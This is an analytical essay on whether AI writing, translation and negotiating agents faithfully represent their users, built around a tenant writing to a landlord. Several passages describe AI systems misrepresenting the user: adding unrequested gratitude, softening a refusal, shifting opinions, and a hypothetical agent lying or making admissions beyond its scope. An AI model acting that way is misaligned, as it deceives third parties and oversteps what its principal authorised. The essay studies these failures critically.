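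Google DeepMind's product page, *Live dialogue*, advertises that the model captures "not just what they said, but how they said it". But much of how people say things lies in their choice of words, which intonation, pacing and pitch don't include. Suppose Mr Hale spoke only Polish and the tenant phoned him. The translator could reproduce the tenant's weary, clipped delivery exactly and still have them say, in polite standard Polish, that they may have to withhold the rent. The Barnsley accent would also be lost, since Polish has no equivalent. Sanas's call-centre software does roughly the reverse, changing a worker's accent and keeping her words.

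This combination could mislead Mr Hale more than a flat computer voice would. A human interpreter speaks in her own voice, which reminds listeners that someone else chose the words. If Mr Hale hears the tenant's own tone, he has less reason to suspect that the refusal was firmer in English. He may conclude that the tenant is upset but willing to bargain. Tang's listeners in Taiwan similarly took an interpreter's hesitations as a sign of fidelity.

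According to Google's *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, the translation mode takes audio and a target language but no instructions, so developers can't correct its wording by telling it to keep a tenant's swearing or address Mr Hale informally. The sound isn't reliable either. Google's *Gemini 3.5 Audio Model Card* warns that a voice may shift after a long pause, change gender, or get stuck when several people speak in quick succession, and that the model can have trouble identifying the language of someone with a non-native accent.

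### Caricature, old habits and impersonation

A system that learns someone's habits can overdo them. Suppose the tenant writes *nowt* in 40 percent of the places where *nothing* would fit. A program that always picks the candidate most typical of the tenant may write *nowt* nearly every time, because each use makes the text look more like the profile. Matching the tenant's rate over many messages would avoid this, but a program that scores one message at a time can't do that. Kantharuban and colleagues warn that exaggerated dialect can seem inauthentic, and that people may not want a model to write in their idiolect at all.

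A profile also preserves habits its owner might want to lose. Yao and colleagues give the example of someone who apologizes too much to senior colleagues. PersonaMail would save the apologies as a preference and let the person reuse them with a click, which would give the person fewer chances to notice the habit. The researchers suggest that such programs periodically ask users to reconsider their saved preferences.

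The profile can also pick up the model's habits. Baumler's participants accepted AI phrasing as their own, so a system that learned from every message its user sent would gradually record the model's style as the user's. Learning only from corrections, as PersonaMail does, is safer, but the system then learns nothing about phrases the user failed to notice.

PersonaMail's records are sensitive. An ordinary mailbox shows what someone wrote to a manager, but these records also label the user's fear of the manager and the ways the user tries to placate them. Yao and colleagues call this a "social graph of vulnerability" and point out that a fraudster could use it to write closely targeted messages. They recommend encrypting the records and letting users inspect and delete them. Marked corrections carry much less of this risk because they need no profile.

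Anyone who obtains a good enough profile can also write as its owner. A scammer with the tenant's profile could ask Mr Hale to return a deposit to a new account, and the missing articles and the *nowt* would make the request more convincing. In speech, the familiar voice would add to the deception. Google puts an inaudible watermark, SynthID, in all the audio its models generate, so that software can identify it as AI-made. This helps expose AI recordings passed off as natural speech. But a genuine call through the translator carries the same watermark as a forged one, so Mr Hale can't use it to check whether the tenant authorized the words. For that he would need proof of identity separate from the voice, such as a call back to a number he already has.

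## What it means for an AI system to represent its principal faithfully

The chatbot that turned the tenant's note into a business letter did what the tenant asked, and the tenant may well have been pleased. But the letter misrepresented the tenant to Mr Hale as grateful for the heater and undecided about the rent. An AI system can therefore follow an instruction and satisfy the person who gave it while misrepresenting that person to someone else. Research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people want, mostly considers a system and its user. Here there is also a recipient, who has to learn the user's position from what the system produces.

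### Trying to do what the principal wants

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling an AI system aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He later called this *intent alignment*, including in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. The definition concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its employer likes them is aligned but mistaken if the employer prefers oranges. An aligned assistant would also try to judge when a question is important enough to interrupt its employer.

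The letter to Mr Hale could have come from an aligned system. Perhaps the chatbot took "more professional" to include a softer line on the rent, which would be a mistake like the apples. Or perhaps tuning had taught it to write the kind of letter that raters like, whoever the sender is, in which case it wasn't really trying to do what this tenant wanted. The letter would look the same either way. Critics of the definition argue that no clear line separates a system that is wrong about what its user wants from one that is pursuing something else. The tenant loses the refusal in both cases, but a developer needs to know the difference, because more information about the user would help the first system and might do nothing for the second.

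Intent alignment also creates no duty to the landlord, Mr Hale, so any such duty must have another basis. If the tenant wants him to believe, falsely, that a doctor has blamed the damp, a system that tries to do what the tenant wants will help.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have worked on a similar problem for much longer. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin began with the literal meaning of the word, which is to make present something that is absent. She examined several accounts of what makes someone a representative: having authority to act for others, having to answer for the results, resembling the people represented, or standing for them as a symbol. Pitkin thought all of these left out the activity of representing, which she described as acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them.

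Her distinction separates things that are easy to confuse in an AI tool. Pressing "send" gives the letter the tenant's authority, and a style profile makes it sound like the tenant. But a message full of *nowt* and missing articles, sent with the tenant's permission, could still concede the tenant's position on rent.

Pitkin also took up an old dispute about what representatives should do when they disagree with the people they represent. A *delegate* follows instructions, while a *trustee* uses independent judgment. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's position in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgment to their opinion would be betraying them. The delegate's defenders reply that under Burke's arrangement the voters aren't present at all, only the representative's idea of what is good for them. Pitkin thought each side was partly right. Someone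 who only carries out orders is closer to a tool than a representative, but someone who persistently acts against people's wishes isn't representing them either. She thought a representative could depart from those wishes for a good reason, but had to be able to explain that reason in terms of the people's interests.

The chatbot acted as a trustee when it thanked Mr Hale, and it may even have been right that thanking him would help get the boiler fixed. But the tenant can object only after noticing the change. Burke's voters, by contrast, knew what he had done in their name, and he gave up the Bristol seat six years later when he was clearly going to lose it.

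Unlike Burke, an AI system can usually consult its principal before it acts, so it can use its judgment when advising the tenant and follow the tenant's instructions when writing to Mr Hale. Withholding rent can expose a tenant to eviction, for example, and a good assistant would point that out in the chat. If the tenant still wants to refuse, the assistant should make the refusal in the letter as firm as it was in the note.

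This division doesn't settle how to recognize a faithful text. Four criteria are plausible, and each one fails in some cases.

### The principal's approval

The simplest criterion of faithful representation is that the principal has read and approved the text. This respects the principal's authority over their own words, and nobody has to theorize about what the principal really meant.

The experiments in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* are the best evidence against relying on the writer's approval. When writers preferred the AI's paragraph to their own, their reason in 52 percent of cases was that it reflected their opinion better. The analysis of readers' impressions left out paragraphs that writers liked less than their own, so the distortions it found were in text the writers had been willing to use. These distortions included a more extreme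 stance, which most writers objected to.

Some of the writers must have been right to approve the AI's text, because it expressed their opinions better than they had. But that can't be true of most of them, since the AI made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate overall. People seem to approve a text as a whole, without approving each change in it.

Approval fails more completely when the principal can't read the text. The tenant can't judge a Polish letter, and translating it back into English only partly helps. If the Polish is slightly too polite, the program may translate it back as ordinary English politeness, which the tenant would approve without noticing the problem.

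### The changes the principal would have made

A stricter criterion than the principal's approval is whether the principal would have made the same changes, given the time. Abdulhai and colleagues in effect applied this criterion when they compared AI revisions with students' own. Unlike approval, it gives developers a benchmark for how much an edit should change.

Suppose, though, that Mr Hale has another tenant, a Polish learner of English who writes "Actually I have no heating". He means he has none at present, because the Polish word *aktualnie* means "currently". He thinks the sentence is right, so he would not have corrected it. An editor who leaves it alone passes the test but lets Mr Hale misunderstand the tenant.

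People also change their minds while they revise. One of the students weighed both sides in the first draft and came out against self-driving cars in the second. A model that predicted this change and wrote it into the first draft would have matched the student's revision, but it would have committed the student to a conclusion they had not yet reached. The criterion hardly applies to translation, because there is no fact about how a tenant from Barnsley would have phrased the refusal in Polish.

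One could repair the criterion by asking what the principal would change if they knew what the editor knows. The learner would then correct *actually*. But a tenant who knew how Mr Hale reacts to swearing might cut *bugger all*, and one who knew how he reacts to ultimatums might soften the refusal. The more knowledge the editor attributes to the tenant, the more the result reflects the editor's judgment, as with Burke.

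### What readers conclude

Another approach is to compare what readers of the original and readers of the new text conclude about the writer and the writer's position. Hale wanted interpreters to meet roughly this standard. The letter to Mr Hale would fail it, since he would learn from the letter that the rent is negotiable.

But readers can misunderstand the original. If Mr Hale misread the tenant's *while*, a version that left him with the same belief would preserve his mistake. The comparison therefore needs a reader who understands the speaker's language, such as a neighbour in Barnsley. If Mr Hale is prejudiced against dialect, a version that leaves his opinion of the tenant unchanged also preserves that prejudice, and the tenant has every right to want him to think differently.

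Averages can also hide failures. For example, the average gain in apparent confidence that Röttger and colleagues found combines a gain of about 18 points for people whose own paragraphs had sounded unsure with one of fewer than 3 for those who already sounded sure. Chance explains some of that difference, because a paragraph with unusually low ratings will tend to do better on a second attempt. But the ratings also became less spread out, so part of the effect is real. A system might even leave the average unchanged by making timid people sound bolder and bold people sound more timid. To test faithfulness, researchers would have to compare each writer's own text with the system's version.

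### Equivalent outcomes

A person who sends a representative to a meeting may not care about the representative's exact words as long as the outcome is the same as if they had gone themselves. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a formal definition.

In their setup, each person has a *behaviour*, π, which gives the probability of everything they might say in a given situation. A *mechanism*, τ, takes what everyone says and produces the next situation, and after a fixed number of steps there is an outcome ω. The function $Q(\omega)$ lists what that outcome is worth to each participant. Let $\pi^*$ be the behaviour of the people themselves and $\tilde{\pi}$ the behaviour when AI representatives replace some or all of them. The quality of the representation is then

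$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*,\tau}\,[Q(\omega)],\ \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi},\tau}\,[Q(\omega)]\Big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two averages are. A lower value is better. The maximum means that a representative has to do well with every mechanism and every way of valuing outcomes under consideration.

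Jarrett and colleagues compare this outcome standard with cloning, where the representative says each thing with the same probability as the person would. They consider cloning too strong a requirement, because much of what people say doesn't affect the outcome, and too weak as a way to evaluate imperfect copies, because small errors compound. If an agent that writes to Mr Hale has a 5 percent chance per message of conceding something the tenant wouldn't, it has about a 40 percent chance of doing so at least once in ten messages. They prove that every clone meets the outcome standard, and that a representative can also meet it while varying any features of speech that don't affect anyone's expected payoff.

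An invented example shows what the maximum does. Suppose Mr Hale would fix the boiler within a week with probability 0.6, whether he gets the tenant's note or the polite letter. If the tenant values only a repair within the week, the two texts are equivalent. But the tenant may later show the text to a housing officer. The officer gets the repair done with probability 0.8 after reading the note, which makes clear that the tenant has complained repeatedly, and 0.5 after reading the letter. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the absolute difference between the probabilities, the polite letter scores 0.3, because the maximum takes the larger of the two differences, 0 and 0.3.

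The experiment used records of 1,662 discussions among small groups of people in Britain. In each discussion, participants wrote their opinions on a political question, and an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement. The participants then criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write each person's criticism based on that person's opinion and the draft, then tested the models on people and questions they had not seen. When the trained models replaced one participant or all of them, the revised statements were worth about as much to the participants as the original revisions. Models without this training did clearly worse.

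One published example concerns a wealth tax. The participant supported some tax but worried that a severe one would drive wealthy people and their money away. The smaller trained model wrote that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well. The larger one also agreed but added that the tax should not be severe enough to make people leave. Neither response sounded like the participant, and only the larger model's included the objection.

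The smaller model could still do little damage to the outcome, because the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. When only one person's criticism came from a model, the choice of model hardly affected how closely the new consensus matched the old one. A model can easily pass an outcome test if the mediator ignores its criticism. The researchers also measured payoffs by using another model to predict how far people would agree, rather than asking the participants. They acknowledge that human endorsement is the firmest basis for calling anything a representative, which brings back the problems with using approval as the criterion.

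Outcome equivalence fails most clearly when an agent gets the right result by the wrong means. Suppose the tenant, arguing in person, would have got the boiler fixed on Thursday, and the agent gets it fixed on Thursday by falsely telling Mr Hale that the child is in hospital. Under the formula, this is faithful representation unless the outcome's value includes the tenant's honesty. If $\mathcal{L}$ ignores direction, the formula also counts a repair on Wednesday as a departure, even though a tenant wouldn't object to an earlier repair.

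The criteria are more useful together. A reader who knows the tenant's language should find the same position in both texts, expressed with the same firmness and certainty. The tenant needs to approve any changes to how they come across as a person, preferably one by one. Outcomes are a reasonable check on an agent that acts alone, as long as somebody also reads what it wrote.

### What the companies tell their models

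OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models that when they translate, reformat or otherwise transform a text, they "should not change any aspects of the text" that nobody asked them to change. In a chat, the model may alert the user to other changes that seem warranted, but when software will use the output directly, it should make the requested change without comment. This wording is from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, and apart from small edits they list no change to this rule.

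The rule is a good one, and the grammar edit that deleted *perhaps* broke it. But OpenAI illustrates it only with computer code, where a model adds type labels and leaves a possible bug alone. The rule is harder to apply to prose. A translator changes every word, so the rule needs to specify which aspects of the text should survive, and OpenAI doesn't specify them. The rule also doesn't settle how much a model may change when asked to make writing "more professional", which was the tenant's problem.

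Another of OpenAI's examples resembles the tenant's case but does not address it. A user who is "SO OVER" a job asks for a professional resignation letter that shows how tired they are of missing promotions. OpenAI's sample bad answer offers a letter that "communicates gratitude", which the user had not expressed. OpenAI faults this answer for ignoring savings goals the user had mentioned in the past, but does not object to the gratitude.

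A separate rule lets models translate, paraphrase or correct sensitive content that users supply, provided they add nothing disallowed. That should let a model keep most of a speaker's swearing. OpenAI also tells its models not to mislead "the user, developer, or third parties" through false statements or omissions, and rules out white lies. A user can override this default only with an explicit instruction. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model may infer a preferred tone from context, but that any departure from truthfulness should be requested, so that it is visible. By that logic, a user who asks for a professional tone hasn't authorized the model to add thanks for a useless heater. OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target, so its models may not yet follow it.

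Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. Under it, Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally and stay within the scope of what it has been asked and authorized to do. If Claude won't do all of a task, it should say so and not pass off a weaker version as its best work. It should basically never lie to or deceive anyone it interacts with, and it should not deceive third parties on behalf of the people it works for.

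OpenAI and Anthropic differ, at least on paper, on whether a model may mislead outsiders. OpenAI's models should not do so by default, but an explicit instruction can override that default, although OpenAI's usage policies may still forbid the deception. Anthropic includes not deceiving outsiders among the standards of a conscientious professional. Both companies leave a gap when the model drafts something for a person to send. Anthropic's honesty rules cover what Claude sincerely asserts, and exclude persuasive writing that a user has requested. A thank-you that Claude adds to the tenant's letter without being asked isn't Claude's own assertion, but it isn't quite the tenant's either. Goffman's distinction between author and principal would help here. Neither company gives its models a rule about preserving dialect or a person's habits of phrase.

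### Choosing a default

Most people will never specify how much of their voice they want to keep, so a developer has to choose a default.

The best argument for preserving a voice unless the user asks for changes is that unwanted words are easier to spot than missing ones. The tenant can see and delete an unwanted *nowt* that the system kept, but has to notice that an *I reckon* is missing before restoring it. This default disadvantages people who don't know what to ask for, such as the learner who wrote *actually*. Some of them turned to the tool because they couldn't judge their own English.

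Normalizing text unless the user objects would suit those people, and probably most people who paste a letter into a chatbot. It also spares writers who face prejudice from having to mention it. But it treats silence as agreement, and some of the apparent demand for it comes from the pressure on each writer to match the others. The worst problem in practice is that current models change the opinions a writer expresses as well as the grammar and tone, and as long as they do, a user's silence is poor evidence of consent.

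In principle, asking the tenant first is the best option, because only the tenant knows whether the letter is meant to hurry Mr Hale or to build a case against him. But asking takes the tenant's time and attention. OpenAI warns that frequent requests for confirmation can train people to approve everything, in which case the tenant would be approving wording without examining it. In a live conversation, there may be no time to ask.

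A rough calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. Let $p$ be the probability that the system's guess is wrong, $C$ the cost of a wrong guess and $a$ the cost of asking. The system should ask if

$$p \times C > a.$$

Suppose answering a question takes the tenant half a minute, and the system has a 30 percent chance of guessing wrong. A wrong guess about *nowt* takes perhaps ten seconds to fix, an expected loss of three seconds, so the system should guess. A wrong guess about the refusal might lead to two hours of argument with Mr Hale, an expected loss of 36 minutes, so the system should ask. This assumes that the tenant would notice a wrong guess about *nowt*, and that the system can recognize its own uncertainty, which a model that habitually softens refusals may not do.

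The calculation favours a default that varies with the task and the part of the voice. The system would keep the speaker's stance in every task unless the user specifically asked to change it. It would change register when asked. It would leave idiom alone when correcting text, replace it when the user wants standard English, and accept some loss of it in translation. If a translation required a choice the speaker never made, such as how familiarly to address Mr Hale, the system would ask once and remember the answer.

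This is the most defensible of the four defaults, but also the hardest to build and explain. Users would find it less predictable than a single rule. The system must separate register from stance, which overlap in phrases like *sick of telling you*. That phrase doesn't fit easily in a business letter, but "I have reported this several times and am not willing to wait any longer" does, and it keeps both the history and the impatience. When the system can't find such a version, it should show the tenant what would be lost in the new register.

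### Insults and threats

Suppose the note had called Mr Hale a tight-fisted bastard. If the tenant only wants a translation, the insult should stay, as it would under the court interpreters' codes. An editor asked for a professional letter can remove the name-calling, but the tenant may well want to keep the accusation that Mr Hale is saving money at the family's expense.

A threat is different because Mr Hale may need to act on it. If the tenant writes "I'll put your windows through" and the system renders this as "I will take further steps", it hides a danger from Mr Hale and hides from the tenant that the threat was never delivered. Improving the threat would be worse. The system can decline to write it or, in some settings, translate it exactly. Either way, it should tell the tenant what it has done. OpenAI usefully limits its exception for translation to information, so a model may not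 carry out a prohibited action just because it is a "translation" of something the user supplied. Telling a user what a threatening letter means is information, whereas delivering the threat to Mr Hale looks more like an action.

An interpreter in the room can't always decline to translate a threat, since refusing to speak may leave a frightened listener guessing. Saying plainly that the other person has made a threat would at least be accurate, and the listener would know that the interpreter was speaking for themselves.

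### Seeming more expert than one is

A tenant who knows nothing about boilers might ask the chatbot to make the letter sound as if it were written by someone who does. A system that considers only the tenant's intentions has no reason to refuse. But Mr Hale, or the plumber he sends, would draw false conclusions from the letter and might rely on them.

A tenant's request for help with a message to a plumber can mean several things. Replacing "the thing on the wall" with "the thermostat" helps the tenant say what they already mean. Adding that the diverter valve has probably failed supplies a diagnosis the tenant doesn't have, and signing the message as a gas engineer is fraud. A practical test is whether the tenant could explain to the plumber why they suspect the valve, beyond saying that a chatbot suggested it. The system could explain the diagnosis in the chat and let the tenant decide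 whether to pass it on as a suggestion.

Much of this inflation happens without the writer asking for it. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance multiplied the odds of readers placing a writer in a higher educational category by 5.3. This does harm when readers use the prose to judge the person's writing ability, as an examiner or an employer hiring a writer does. But a well-written letter about damp from someone who left school at sixteen doesn't mislead its reader about the damp, and it would be unreasonable to treat every clear sentence as a false claim to a degree.

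### What the listener may know

Mr Hale might think he has a right to know that AI wrote the letter. The best argument for this is that people infer effort and feeling from a person's words. An apology works partly because somebody had to find the words, and a recipient who later learns that a machine wrote it may feel cheated. He might also want to know whom to believe if the wording turns out to be wrong.

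But a tenant whose sister had helped with the letter would not owe Mr Hale an explanation. Readers think less of writers who disclose AI help, so a general duty to disclose would most harm the people who need the help most, including those writing in a second language. Mr Hale would also learn very little from the disclosure, because the same notice would appear whether the AI had corrected a comma or invented a concession.

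Recipients have a stronger claim to know who chose the words when they treat the way a text is written as evidence, as with a personal reference or a statement to a court, or when they rely on a machine translation. Disclosing a machine translation also protects the speaker, because a landlord who knows that software translated a tenant's refusal can ask whether the tenant meant it. Attaching the original would be better still, because the landlord could then have a doubtful sentence checked, which people who depend on English-only court transcripts can't do.

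Someone talking to a machine in real time should be able to find out that it is a machine. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to a person who sincerely asks. That covers Mr Hale if he thinks to ask, but he has little reason to when the agent writes from the tenant's own address.

### An agent that negotiates unseen

When an agent answers Mr Hale by itself, the tenant can't approve each message in advance, and reading them all afterwards would remove most of the benefit. OpenAI requires such agents to work within an agreed scope that specifies which goals they may pursue, what costs are acceptable, and when they must stop for approval. The agent may not exceed that scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest, so OpenAI's rule clearly treats it as a delegate rather than a trustee.

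A tenant who defines the agent's scope by goals and costs can set a minimum of two weeks' rent off and prevent the agent from accepting one. But the agent could still write that the tenant understands how busy Mr Hale must be, or admit that the tenant should have reported the damp sooner. Neither statement costs any money that day, but the admission could matter a great deal if the dispute reaches court, and Mr Hale may conclude from the sympathy that this tenant can wait.

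The agent's scope should therefore cover statements as well as deals. The tenant could approve a short account of their position at the start, with the refusal in their own words, and leave the agent free to arrange days and times. The agent would have to check with the tenant before making an offer, threat, apology or admission, since any of these commits the tenant to something new. It would identify itself to Mr Hale and tell him which matters it could settle. It would also keep the full exchange so that the tenant could see what it had said on their behalf.

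Even with a record, the tenant bears some risk because they may not open it until something goes wrong. Jarrett and colleagues present their representatives as a tool for simulating decisions and do not advocate using them to replace people who can be held responsible for the result. If an agent does replace such a person, the tenant needs a quick way to correct it. Mr Hale needs to know how late a correction can arrive, because by then he may already have booked the plumber based on what the agent told him.
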